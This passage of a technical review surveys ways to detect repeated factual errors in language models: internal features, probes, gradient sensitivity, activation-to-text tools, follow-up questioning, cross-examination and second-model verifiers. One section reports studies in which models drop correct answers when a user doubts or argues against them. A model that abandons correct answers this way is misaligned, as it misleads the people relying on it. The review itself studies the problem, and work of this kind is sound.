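Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and says it has no record of such a person. Asked about Michael Jordan, it answers basketball. The graphs suggest that the model declines by default and answers only when something suppresses the default:

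1. Any question in the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features.
2. A name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which push the "can't answer" features up further. This also seems to happen by default.
3. If the model has learned about the person, "known entity" and "known answer" features become active and suppress both groups.
4. With refusal suppressed, the features that favour an answer of the right type win, and the model produces the most plausible one.

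The third step depends on recognising the person, which the model can do without having the fact. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several of the known-entity features from the Jordan prompt were active and were suppressing the refusal features. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, none of the known-answer features were active, and the model answered that it couldn't name a paper.

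Steering mostly supported this account. Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name seemingly random sports, including chess. Suppressing them on the Karpathy question eventually produced a refusal. But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question. The interventions also had to be large, and the researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their account of the Karpathy error rests on a single prompt.

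The Karpathy case is a problem for detection because the known-entity features suggest that the model knows the answer even when a familiar name has led it to a wrong one. These features were weaker than on the Jordan question, so a detector might use their strength rather than just their presence. That would work only if correct answers about moderately famous people don't show the same weak activity, which the article doesn't test.

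Steering a model towards refusal is also easier than steering it towards the truth. Simhi and colleagues corrected some known-answer errors by steering, but most stayed wrong. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) steered along the directions that probes had found, but this didn't turn false answers into factual ones in any of the seven models tested, which ranged from 117 million to 7 billion parameters. In every model above 410 million parameters, a simple measure of output confidence also detected errors better than the probe did. So the internal signal isn't always the stronger one, at least when the test set mixes confident errors with hesitant ones.

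### Answers a model encodes but does not give

Refusal features concern whether the model recognises a subject. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether the right answer itself can be present when the model doesn't produce it. They define knowledge as ranking. Take every pair made of one correct and one plausible wrong answer to a question, and count how often a scoring method *S* puts the correct one higher:

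$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(a) > S(\tilde a)\big]$$

Here Ω is the set of pairs. A method is *external* if it uses only the model's output probabilities and *internal* if it can use activations. A model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal method ranks answers better than every external one.

The researchers tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and had a language model grade them. If the right answer never came up, they added it by hand. They compared an internal method, a linear probe, with three external ones: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model replies "True" when asked to check the answer.

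The question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" shows how these can differ. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma-2-9B scored the candidate answers as follows.

| Candidate | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
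| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model's probability of generating each answer ranks the correct one higher in three pairs, the "True" check does so in five, and the probe in all eight. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 samples.

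The probe did better than every external method in all twelve combinations of model and relation. The average gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the model never generated the right answer, but the probe still ranked it above every wrong one.

Chance could account for some of that 9%. With nine wrong candidates, a random order puts the right answer first one time in ten, but most questions sampled 1,000 times probably have far more candidates, which makes a chance success less likely. A bias toward answers the model was likely to give would be a more serious problem, but it doesn't explain the result, because a probe with that bias would have ranked the never-sampled answers near the bottom. The probe could have learned such a bias because its correct training examples were the model's greedy answers and its wrong ones came from high-temperature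 sampling.

Hidden knowledge is relevant to known-answer errors, where a better answer is available to compare with the model's. It also casts doubt on some apparent false beliefs, because the probe sometimes scores the right answer higher even when the model repeats an error through 1,000 samples. Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording per question, so the model might have given some of these right answers if the question had been worded differently.

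Turning the ranking into a detector is harder. The probe gives "BMW" 0.024, which is low enough to flag, but it gives the correct answer, "Volvo", only 0.080. Ranking answers well within each question doesn't guarantee that one threshold will work across questions. Comparing the model's answer with a better one also requires having the better one. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the missing correct answers to the candidates raised it to 32.0%, but a deployed system has no answer key to add them from.

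### Gradient sensitivity

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, call repeated errors *stubborn hallucinations* and propose that they differ from facts in the shape of the model's *loss*, the negative log-probability of an answer as a function of the model's weights. A model that met a fact in many contexts should have many overlapping ways of producing it, so small changes to the weights barely raise the loss and the fact sits in a wide, flat basin. A falsehood memorised from a few noisy examples should sit in a narrow, steep one. The two basins can be equally deep, in which case the two answers are equally probable.

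The technical measure of steepness is the largest eigenvalue, λ<sub>max</sub>, of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, the *Hessian*. It is expensive to compute for a large model, so Liew and colleagues use noise instead:

1. Get the model's answer to the question and pick out the named entity in it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on the entity's tokens, which shows how the loss would change with each weight in the last layer. Call it **g**<sub>clean</sub>.
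3. Add random noise to the numbers that represent the question's tokens at the model's input, and compute the gradient again for the same answer. Call it **g**<sub>pert</sub>.
4. Combine the two:

$$S = \lVert \mathbf{g}_{\text{clean}} \rVert \cdot \big(1 - \cos(\mathbf{g}_{\text{clean}}, \mathbf{g}_{\text{pert}})\big)$$

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A clean gradient of (3, 4) has length 5. If noise turns it into (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the score is 0.2. If noise turns it into (4, −3), the cosine is 0 and the score is 5. In one of Liew and colleagues' examples, Llama-3-8B named Oracle instead of Ceefax as the world's first teletext service, and the score was 87. The correct answer "troposphere" to a question about the atmosphere scored 20.

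To test the method on errors that the model repeats across samples, they drew five answers per question at temperature 1 and kept only the questions whose answers mostly agreed. The table shows AUROCs on this subset, except in the last column, which shows the method's AUROC on all questions.

| Model | Dataset | Semantic entropy | Best of six rival methods | Gradient sensitivity | Gradient sensitivity, all questions |
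|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.687 | 0.698 | 0.763 |
| Llama-2-7B | SQuAD | 0.584 | 0.622 | 0.737 | 0.692 |
| Llama-2-7B | Natural Questions | 0.612 | 0.675 | 0.702 | 0.695 |
| Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.663 | 0.695 | 0.719 | 0.813 |
| Llama-3-8B | SQuAD | 0.592 | 0.664 | 0.782 | 0.774 |
| Llama-3-8B | Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.761 | 0.766 | 0.771 |

Gradient sensitivity scores highest on every dataset, but its lead is about 0.03 or less outside SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. The answers in the subset also agree less than its name suggests. Semantic entropy would score 0.5 if every question's answers agreed completely, but it scores up to 0.715, so some answers must still disagree.

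The results also depend heavily on how answers are labeled. Liew and colleagues labeled answers by their similarity in meaning to a reference answer, and gradient sensitivity ranked first in all twelve tests on the full datasets. When they counted shared words instead, it ranked first in six, and it did not rank first on SQuAD with any of the three models. For Llama-2-7B on SQuAD, the switch raised semantic entropy's score from 0.484 to 0.751.

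A more basic problem is that the main theorem behind the score assumes the model sits at a minimum of the loss for the clean question, where the gradient is zero. The first factor of the score would then be zero, and so would the score, for facts and errors alike. The theorem also bounds the length of the *noisy* gradient, at about λ<sub>max</sub> times the size of the disturbance, while the score uses the length of the clean one. Liew and colleagues reply in part that steep curvature produces a large random change in the gradient, which would turn it away from its original direction. This gives a reason for the cosine term but not for the clean length.

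The clean length has a simpler interpretation. For a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw output scores is the predicted distribution **p** minus a vector with a 1 at the chosen token *y*, and

$$\lVert \mathbf{p} - \mathbf{e}_y \rVert \le \sqrt{2}\,(1 - p_y)$$

The gradient in the last layer is this vector multiplied by a matrix that depends on the network. If the token has a probability of 0.98, the vector's length is at most 0.028. At 0.5 it can be 0.71, about 25 times larger. Other things being equal, the score falls towards zero as the model becomes certain, so it partly measures ordinary uncertainty. Errors like Llama's answer of hydrogen gas, which had a probability of 0.98, would be the hardest for the score to catch.

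Liew and colleagues did calculate λ<sub>max</sub> for 50 facts and 50 stubborn errors from TriviaQA, which provides the most direct evidence for the curvature hypothesis. It was 2.5 times larger on average for the errors and correlated strongly with the score (*r* = 0.855). But curvature also tends to shrink as probability approaches 1. They required only that each answer's probability exceed 0.8, so the same pattern could appear if, for example, the facts had probabilities of 0.99 and the errors 0.85. Matching the two groups on probability would help to separate these explanations. So would comparing the score with the probability of the entity's tokens alone, which is not one of the six rival methods.

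The noise is also large. At the default setting, its total size is about 8 times that of the original input for Llama-2-7B, 14 times for Llama-3-8B and 47 times for Mistral-7B. An argument about the immediate neighbourhood of a minimum doesn't apply to noise this large. Liew and colleagues take the method's stability as a sign that the basins are large features of the landscape, and report that performance varies by less than 2% across noise levels, but their figures for Llama-2-7B on SQuAD range from 0.692 to 0.798. Replacing the noise with a blank prompt worked about as well.

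None of this makes the AUROCs wrong, and the method may still detect something useful. The most relevant claim here is that the method can catch false-belief errors, since the theory describes memorised falsehoods. The closest test is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Gradient sensitivity scored 0.658 to 0.699 on it, compared with 0.416 to 0.549 for semantic entropy. With Llama-3-8B, asking the model to judge its own answer did nearly as well as gradient sensitivity (0.689). Liew and colleagues expect rare facts to sit in sharp basins too, because models often learn them by rote, so the method is likely to raise false alarms on them.

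### Translating activations into text

All of these signals are numbers that a researcher has to interpret, but newer tools put activations into words. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. A *natural language autoencoder* uses one model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from that description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). In principle, a researcher could use such a tool to find out whether a model was recalling or guessing.

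The only direct trial on factual errors is tiny and appears in an appendix to *Activation Oracles* (2025). The researchers had Qwen3-8B describe the film *Her* and found three errors among fourteen details. They then gave activations from the answer to the oracle and asked it whether Qwen3-8B was confident in each statement. The oracle flagged three statements, two of which were errors. Asking Qwen3-8B follow-up questions about its statements worked about as well, so the researchers dropped the idea.

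Two papers from 2026 test these tools on other kinds of hidden information. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B was better at guessing a writer's age group, historical period or native language from descriptions of its activations than from the text itself, with almost all of the 32 prompts tested. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives some evidence that these tools do more than reconstruct the text the model was reading. The researchers gave identical text to three copies of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word, and the descriptions differed between copies.

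The descriptions can be false, which is a serious drawback in a tool for catching false statements. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured how far the surrounding text supports the claims in these descriptions. They found that the usual training increases unsupported claims along with useful information, and that their alternative training method slows the growth in unsupported claims. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports a related fault in oracles, whose answers don't indicate how certain they are.

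For a yes-or-no question such as whether an answer is wrong, a probe may work better than a text description of the model's activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes classified the same activations more accurately. Unlike a probe, a description could suggest a candidate for the right answer, which would be most useful for known-answer errors. Testing this would take a set of repeated errors on which the model's activations are already known to favour the correct answer.

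## Follow-up questions to the same model

Most users can't read a model's activations, but anyone can ask it a different question about the same fact. The new question may draw on other information in the model and produce an answer that contradicts the first. Supporters of questioning methods argue that a false answer is hard to keep consistent across questions, because the model usually gets some of the related facts right.

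### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model check its own draft in four steps:

1. Write a draft answer.
2. Write questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. Answer those questions separately.
4. Rewrite the draft in light of the answers.

In one example, a user asks ChatGPT to name politicians born in New York, and its draft includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. The model then writes a question for each name, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" Answering each question separately, it gives Chicago for Clinton, Queens (part of New York City) for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg. It then rewrites the list, keeping Trump, dropping the other two and adding Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

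The third step works best when the model can't see its draft, because models tend to repeat errors that are already in the prompt. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared several versions on biographies written by Llama 65B, using FActScore, the percentage of facts that a reference source supports. The plain draft scored 55.9. Answering the questions in the same prompt as the draft raised the score to 60.8, and answering each one in its own prompt raised it to 63.7. Adding a step that explicitly compares each answer with the draft raised it to 71.4. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of self-correction methods, the third step tells the model to ignore previous responses, which is a weaker safeguard than leaving the draft out of the prompt.

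The method also removes correct material. On questions like the one about New York, the share of listed names that were right rose from 0.17 to 0.36. The average list went from 2.95 wrong names to 0.68, but also from 0.59 correct names to 0.38, a loss of over a third. The biographies lost much less correct material. They shrank from 16.6 facts to 12.3 on average. Based on the scores above, supported facts fell from roughly 9.3 to 8.8, while unsupported facts fell by about half.

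The strongest evidence for asking verification questions separately is that the model answered about 70% of them correctly, while only about 17% of the names in the original lists were right. But part of this gap exists because recalling where a named politician was born is easier than finding politicians born in a given city.

Open questions also gave higher precision than yes-or-no questions on a harder set of lists, 0.22 against 0.19. Dhuliawala and colleagues give examples in which ChatGPT agrees with a claim put to it as a yes-or-no question, whether or not the claim is true.

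They acknowledge that the model's knowledge limits what the method can fix. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes the same criticism for engineering questions, where a model without outside data may confirm its own wrong answer.

### Cross-examination

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) uses cross-examination to look for contradictions in a language model's answers. An *examiner* model writes questions about a claim made by an *examinee* model. After reading the answers, the examiner can ask follow-up questions for up to five rounds, and then it judges the claim correct or incorrect. The two can be the same model under different prompts, which is the case relevant to this section.

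In one example, the examinee claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife is, and whether Hera has any connection with marriage. The examinee now names Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and describes Hera as Zeus's wife and the goddess of marriage. The examiner asks for more about Hymenaeus and then rejects the original claim.

Cohen and colleagues report recall and precision, the share of rejected claims that really were wrong. If *P* is precision, *R* recall and *e* the share of all claims that are wrong, the false-alarm rate is

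$$\text{FA} = \frac{R\,e\,(1-P)}{P\,(1-e)}$$

The table applies this to their results for ChatGPT examining itself, with a majority vote over three examinations.

| Dataset | Wrong claims | Precision | Recall | Implied false-alarm rate | Recall of "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 19% | 87% | 76% | 3% | 25% |
| TriviaQA | 23% | 85% | 81% | 4% | 18% |
| Natural Questions | 47% | 82% | 76% | 14% | 29% |
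| PopQA | 54% | 87% | 84% | 15% | 36% |

The last column shows how many wrong claims ChatGPT withdrew when simply asked whether it was sure. Cross-examination caught two to four times as many. But about 15% of ChatGPT's examinations ended without a clear verdict. Cohen and colleagues counted these as rejections, so some of the recall doesn't come from an exposed contradiction. They also didn't separate errors that repeat across samples from those that vary, so the method's recall on the repeated errors could be lower than the table suggests.

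Cohen and colleagues read 96 transcripts to see why examinations fail. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had answered at least one question wrongly. One examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six). When asked, it repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each vertex. Both answers are true of a cube, so the examiner had no contradiction to find. Cohen and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model has stored many wrong facts that are "mutually consistent".

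### Indirect questions about invented references

Language models often cite books and papers that don't exist. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, compared two ways of checking a title without looking it up. The *direct* way is to ask the model whether the paper exists. The *indirect* way is to ask it several times, in separate sessions, for a detail it should know if it is familiar with the paper, such as who wrote it.

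One example is a supposed paper called "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". When asked whether the paper exists, the model answers yes every time. When asked who wrote it, the model lists Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another. The lists share no names, which suggests that the model invented the title.

Follow-up questions still check whether the model's answers agree, but they ask about details on which a false answer is less likely to repeat. If the model has invented a paper, there are no real authors for it to recall, so its answers about who wrote the paper are more likely to vary.

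Each model produced 1,000 computer science titles for the test, and a search engine was used to check whether they existed. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles. Indirect questions detected invented titles better than any single direct question for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, but not for GPT-4, where their AUROC was 0.878 and that of the best direct question was 0.887. Combining the two kinds of question worked best for every model.

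Indirect questions fail when an invented title resembles a real one, because the model can then give the same answer every time. GPT-4 made up "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and in all three sessions credited it to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. Answers about a real but obscure paper can be inconsistent, because a model may have learned that the paper exists without learning who wrote it.

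*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, a 2026 audit of 69,557 citations, tested plain repetition. Citations that came up again in repeated runs of the same model were accurate 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% before filtering. About one in nine of the repeated citations was still wrong. Indirect questions, which the audit didn't test, would be most useful for these citations.

### Asking again after a snowballed error

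A model can also make a false claim to support an earlier one. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. It said no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. When they asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no.

Zhang and colleagues call the false factorization a *snowballed* hallucination. GPT-4 and ChatGPT usually begin their reply to a yes-or-no question with "Yes" or "No", before working out the answer. If that word is wrong, the model tends to continue with an explanation that supports it. The researchers wrote 1,500 questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections to produce this effect. They then extracted the false supporting claims and put them to the same model in a new session. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims, and GPT-4 recognised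 87%.

Every claim in this test was false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The rates therefore don't measure false alarms. Rejecting the factorization shows that the explanation is wrong, which is a good reason to check the answer, but it doesn't settle the original question because 9677 could have other factors.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, found a similar pattern in long chains of reasoning. They gave 2,500 problems to two versions of Qwen3-4B. When a final answer was wrong, a much larger model found the faulty step. If the fault was a false fact, the larger model rewrote it as a standalone question for the small model. In nearly 70% of the cases with a hallucination, the small model answered the standalone question correctly, so these were known-answer errors caused by the surrounding reasoning.

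This result is better than a practical method would achieve, because the large model had the information that the answer was wrong and selected the step to ask about. A practical detector would have to ask about every step, and each extra question adds another chance of a false alarm.

*Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) tries to make a model change a wrong answer by starting its reply with a hedge such as "I am not sure but it could be". It then compares this answer with the model's normal one. Asked when the plaintiff in an 1892 patent case was born, the model answered 1839 normally and 1845 after the hedge. The correct year is 1813, and the method flagged the answer because the two replies differed.

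### Fourteen methods on persistent and recoverable errors

How well all of these methods work depends on how many wrong answers change when the model is asked a different question. As described earlier, Kim and colleagues sorted wrong answers by whether any rewording, instruction or sampling setting corrected them. Here, an error is *recoverable* if at least one variation corrected it, and *persistent* if none did and the model expressed no uncertainty.

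They then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving them only the original questions. These include SelfCheckGPT, detectors that read the model's internal states, methods that change how the model picks its words, and three that bring in external knowledge. They didn't test Chain-of-Verification or cross-examination, so the study shows how many errors follow-up questions could catch, but not how many they do catch.

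The table shows averages for the seven methods that rely on uncertainty estimates. The miss rate is the share of wrong answers that a method fails to flag. The last column shows the share of flagged errors that a method then corrects.

| Labelling | Type of error | Share of errors | Miss rate | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" not offered | Persistent | 36% | 34.2% | 3.9% |
| | Recoverable | 62% | 35.6% | 29.5% |
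| | Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 22.9% | 0.0% |
| "I don't know" offered | Persistent | 4% | 50.4% | 2.2% |
| | Recoverable | 64% | 35.9% | 30.4% |
| | Expressed uncertainty | 32% | 30.8% | 0.4% |

The miss rate rises from 34.2% to 50.4% because the second labelling moves most of the persistent errors into the uncertain group, where the detectors do better, and leaves only the hardest ones. Recombining the 36% using the second set of miss rates gives an average of about 33%, close to the original figure. The 50.4% also comes from a small group of errors, and the miss rate varies widely between methods, with a standard deviation of 33.5 points.

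When "I don't know" is offered as an option, persistent errors that the detectors miss make up about 2% of all errors, and missed recoverable errors about 23%, calculated by multiplying each group's share of errors by its miss rate. Recoverable errors are therefore about two thirds of all the errors these detectors miss, which is encouraging for follow-up questioning. But the miss rates aren't given at a fixed false-alarm rate, so different thresholds could change these proportions.

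Persistent errors are much harder to correct. Methods that supply external knowledge corrected about 20% of them, and methods that intervene during or after generation corrected almost none. Even external knowledge worked better on recoverable errors, possibly because the material supplied didn't always contain the missing fact. Among the uncertainty-based detectors, those that read internal states were best at finding persistent errors, and those that relied on the model's wording were worst.

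Kim and colleagues conclude that researchers should try rewording a question before adding outside knowledge. They reviewed 91 papers on hallucination from five major conferences. Fifteen percent of the papers concluded that outside knowledge was necessary, and most of these hadn't tested whether the errors persisted when the prompt changed.

### Known answers and coherent false beliefs

A follow-up question exposes an error when the model's answer conflicts with its original claim. Such a conflict is likely for a known-answer error, because the model can still produce the right answer and may do so when prompted differently. In the examples above, the model gave the name Hymenaeus and Clinton's birthplace when the question changed.

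A single new question often isn't enough, though. Suppose that each paraphrase has a 15% chance of bringing out the right answer, about the typical rate for Kim and colleagues' recoverable errors. If the chances are independent, ten paraphrases will bring it out at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 0.80$$

The right answer would still usually be outnumbered, so a majority vote would keep the wrong one. A detector can instead flag any disagreement, but it will then also flag correct answers that change under some unusual wording.

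A model that has learned a false belief, such as the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, may repeat it when asked a new question. Asking for supporting detail won't help if the model learned the details from the same sources as the claim.

A model's false belief can conflict with other things it has learned. For example, a model may repeat the myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, even if it has learned that the Wall is only a few metres wide and that the human eye can separate points about one sixtieth of a degree apart, which is roughly 110 kilometres at the Moon's distance. This can happen because ordinary questions don't require the model to combine these facts. An examiner could expose the error by asking about the Wall's width and the limits of eyesight.

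Cohen and colleagues found some support for this kind of questioning. Questions about what must be true if the claim is true appeared in 87.5% of ChatGPT's successful detections and 70% of GPT-3's. But the same model often has to write the questions, and a model that has learned a false claim may not ask about the implication that would refute it. An independent examiner might ask better questions. Many facts also have few implications to test. If a model has learned the wrong birth year for a minor poet, almost everything else it has learned about the poet may be compatible with that year.

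### Correct answers abandoned under pressure

Questioning can also make a model give up a correct answer. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and then challenged the answers in one of four ways. The simplest was "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In the others, the user claimed expertise, expressed distress or said that everyone else disagreed.

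When challenged on a correct answer, Qwen switched to a wrong one 41.8% of the time and Llama 43.1%. The same challenges corrected a wrong first answer only 12.5% of the time for Qwen and 14.0% for Llama. Qwen answered 46.6% of the original pool of questions correctly, so these rates imply that its accuracy would fall to about 33% if a user challenged every answer.

Simple doubt was the most effective challenge for Qwen and the emotional appeal was the most effective for Llama, so a wording that is safe for one model may not be for another. Aamir and Bin Adil also found that checking replies for the correct word underestimates how often the models abandon correct answers, by 18 to 24 percentage points. For example, the reply "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" contains the correct answer while rejecting it.

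Much stronger models have the same problem. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested seven frontier models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. When a model answered correctly in a new session, it then had to respond to a model-written argument for a wrong option. The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. This is a harsher test than a bare follow-up question, because the model sees a detailed case for the wrong option.

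A change of answer could still be useful for detection if wrong answers change more often than right ones. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found this pattern on factual tasks, and reasoning before answering protected correct answers more than wrong ones. But the difference isn't reliable enough to interpret a single change. In about 760,000 controlled tests on eleven frontier models, Huang and Zhang (2026, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*) found that one model reworked the problem when challenged and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without showing any work. They also found that a model's resistance to a user who asserts the opposite answer does little to predict its resistance to one who only expresses doubt.

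The safest versions of these methods avoid the problem by asking neutral questions in a new session without the original answer. The best versions of Chain-of-Verification do this, as do indirect questions about references and the test for snowballed errors. Cross-examination keeps the claim in the conversation, so the examined model may repeat it for consistency or drop it when challenged. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of longer conversations, tracks a related effect, in which false references from a model's first answer reappear in later ones.

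Showing a model its own criticism may be especially risky. In *Who Flips?*, every model abandoned correct answers more often when the researchers presented the opposing argument as the model's own. The increase averaged 7.1 percentage points and reached 18.7.

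## Checking with a second model

Follow-up questions can fail to reveal a model's error, but a model from another company, trained on different text, may not make the same one. Supporters of using a second model, or *verifier*, argue that most confident errors are specific to the model that makes them, so another model can reveal them.

Tan and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B on the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had made a self-consistent error. Llama consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them.

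### The cross-model probe

Tan and colleagues first measured how common self-consistent errors are in five Qwen and four Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On SciQ and TriviaQA, inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models got larger but self-consistent errors did not, so an agreement check misses a growing share of the remaining errors.

To compare detectors fairly, the study used two matched sets of answers for each model and dataset. All the wrong answers in one set were self-consistent errors, and all those in the other were inconsistent errors. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of correct ones, so a probe had equal amounts of training data for each type of error. Llama-3.1-70B graded the answers, and a manual review of 300 grades found one mistake.

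The table shows the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ. "Probability" is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and "self-assessment" is the probability that the model labels its own answer true when prompted to evaluate it.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Self-assessment | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
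| Same-model probe | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Cross-model probe | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Same-model probe, trained on TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Cross-model probe, trained on TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.94 |

The same-model probe detects self-consistent errors much better than semantic entropy does, but it still does worse on them than on inconsistent errors, even though every error in its training set was self-consistent. Its score also drops by 0.06 when it is trained on TriviaQA instead of SciQ, so part of what it learned was specific to the dataset.

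The *cross-model probe* adds evidence from a verifier. The verifier reads the question and the first model's answer without writing anything, and a second probe learns to predict errors from the verifier's activations. If *s*<sub>M</sub> is the score from the probe on the original model and *s*<sub>V</sub> the score from the probe on the verifier, the fused score is

$$s = (1-\lambda)\,s_M + \lambda\,s_V$$

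The weight λ sets how much the verifier counts. At 0 the score depends only on the original model, and at 1 only on the verifier. If the original model's probe gives an answer an error score of 0.2, the verifier's probe gives it 0.9, and λ is 0.85, the fused score is 0.795. Tan and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the one that worked best on validation data.

The fused score beat the same-model probe on self-consistent errors for all four models tested, on both datasets, by 0.015 to 0.082. The verifier was Qwen2.5-14B, or Llama-3.1-70B when Qwen2.5-14B had written the answers.

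### A different model or a better one

These gains could come from the verifier's different training or from its greater knowledge. Tan and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that helps separate the two explanations. They had four verifiers read Qwen2.5-7B's answers on the self-consistent SciQ set, where the model's own probe scored 0.825.

| Verifier | Weight λ | Verifier's probe alone | Fused score |
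|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

With Llama-3.1-70B as the verifier, its probe alone nearly matched the fused score. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weight was 1, so the fused score didn't use the original model. Switching from Qwen to Llama at a similar size raised the fused score by about 0.01, while going from a 3B verifier to one of 70B or more in the same family raised it by about 0.03. Most of the gain from the large verifiers seems to come from size, although this is one model on one dataset. An operator who can run a 70B model could also use it to answer the question instead of the original model.

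More surprisingly, a probe on a 3B model that reads the question and answer does almost as well as a probe on the 7B model that wrote the answer. Much of what the same-model probe detects may therefore be available to any model that reads the same text, not just the model that made the error.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, removed the probe, and with it the need for labelled answers. Their verifier also reads the answer once, and they measure how improbable it finds the answer's tokens. For an answer of *T* tokens *y*₁ to *y*<sub>T</sub> to question *x*, the *cross-model perplexity* is

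$$\text{CMP} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_V(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

where *p*<sub>V</sub> is the verifier's probability for a token, given the question and the tokens before it. If the verifier gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 each, the perplexity is 1.1. If it gives them 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10.

On MMLU, the method had an average AUROC of 0.73 over fifteen pairs of models, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. The verifier's accuracy advantage over the first model made no measurable difference, and the highest scores came from pairs of similarly sized models from different families. On TriviaQA, however, a more knowledgeable verifier helped significantly. The average was 0.78 when the verifier was much more accurate than the first model and 0.59 when their accuracy was close. This fits the pattern in Tan and colleagues' results, since open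 questions require the verifier to know the fact.

The signal can disappear when the two models have similar gaps in their knowledge. Using Qwen-7B to check Mistral-7B on TriviaQA gave an AUROC of 0.42, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own entropy. A correct answer can also have high perplexity because of its wording.

Gorbett and Jana also tried two simpler checks on pairs in which the verifier was at least five points more accurate. Asking the verifier whether the answer was correct gave AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.60. Having the verifier answer the question itself and comparing the two answers gave 0.76 to 0.90. Comparing answers takes more computation because the verifier must write its own, but it worked better than perplexity on all four benchmarks, with the largest advantage on arithmetic problems.

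### Comparing answers across models

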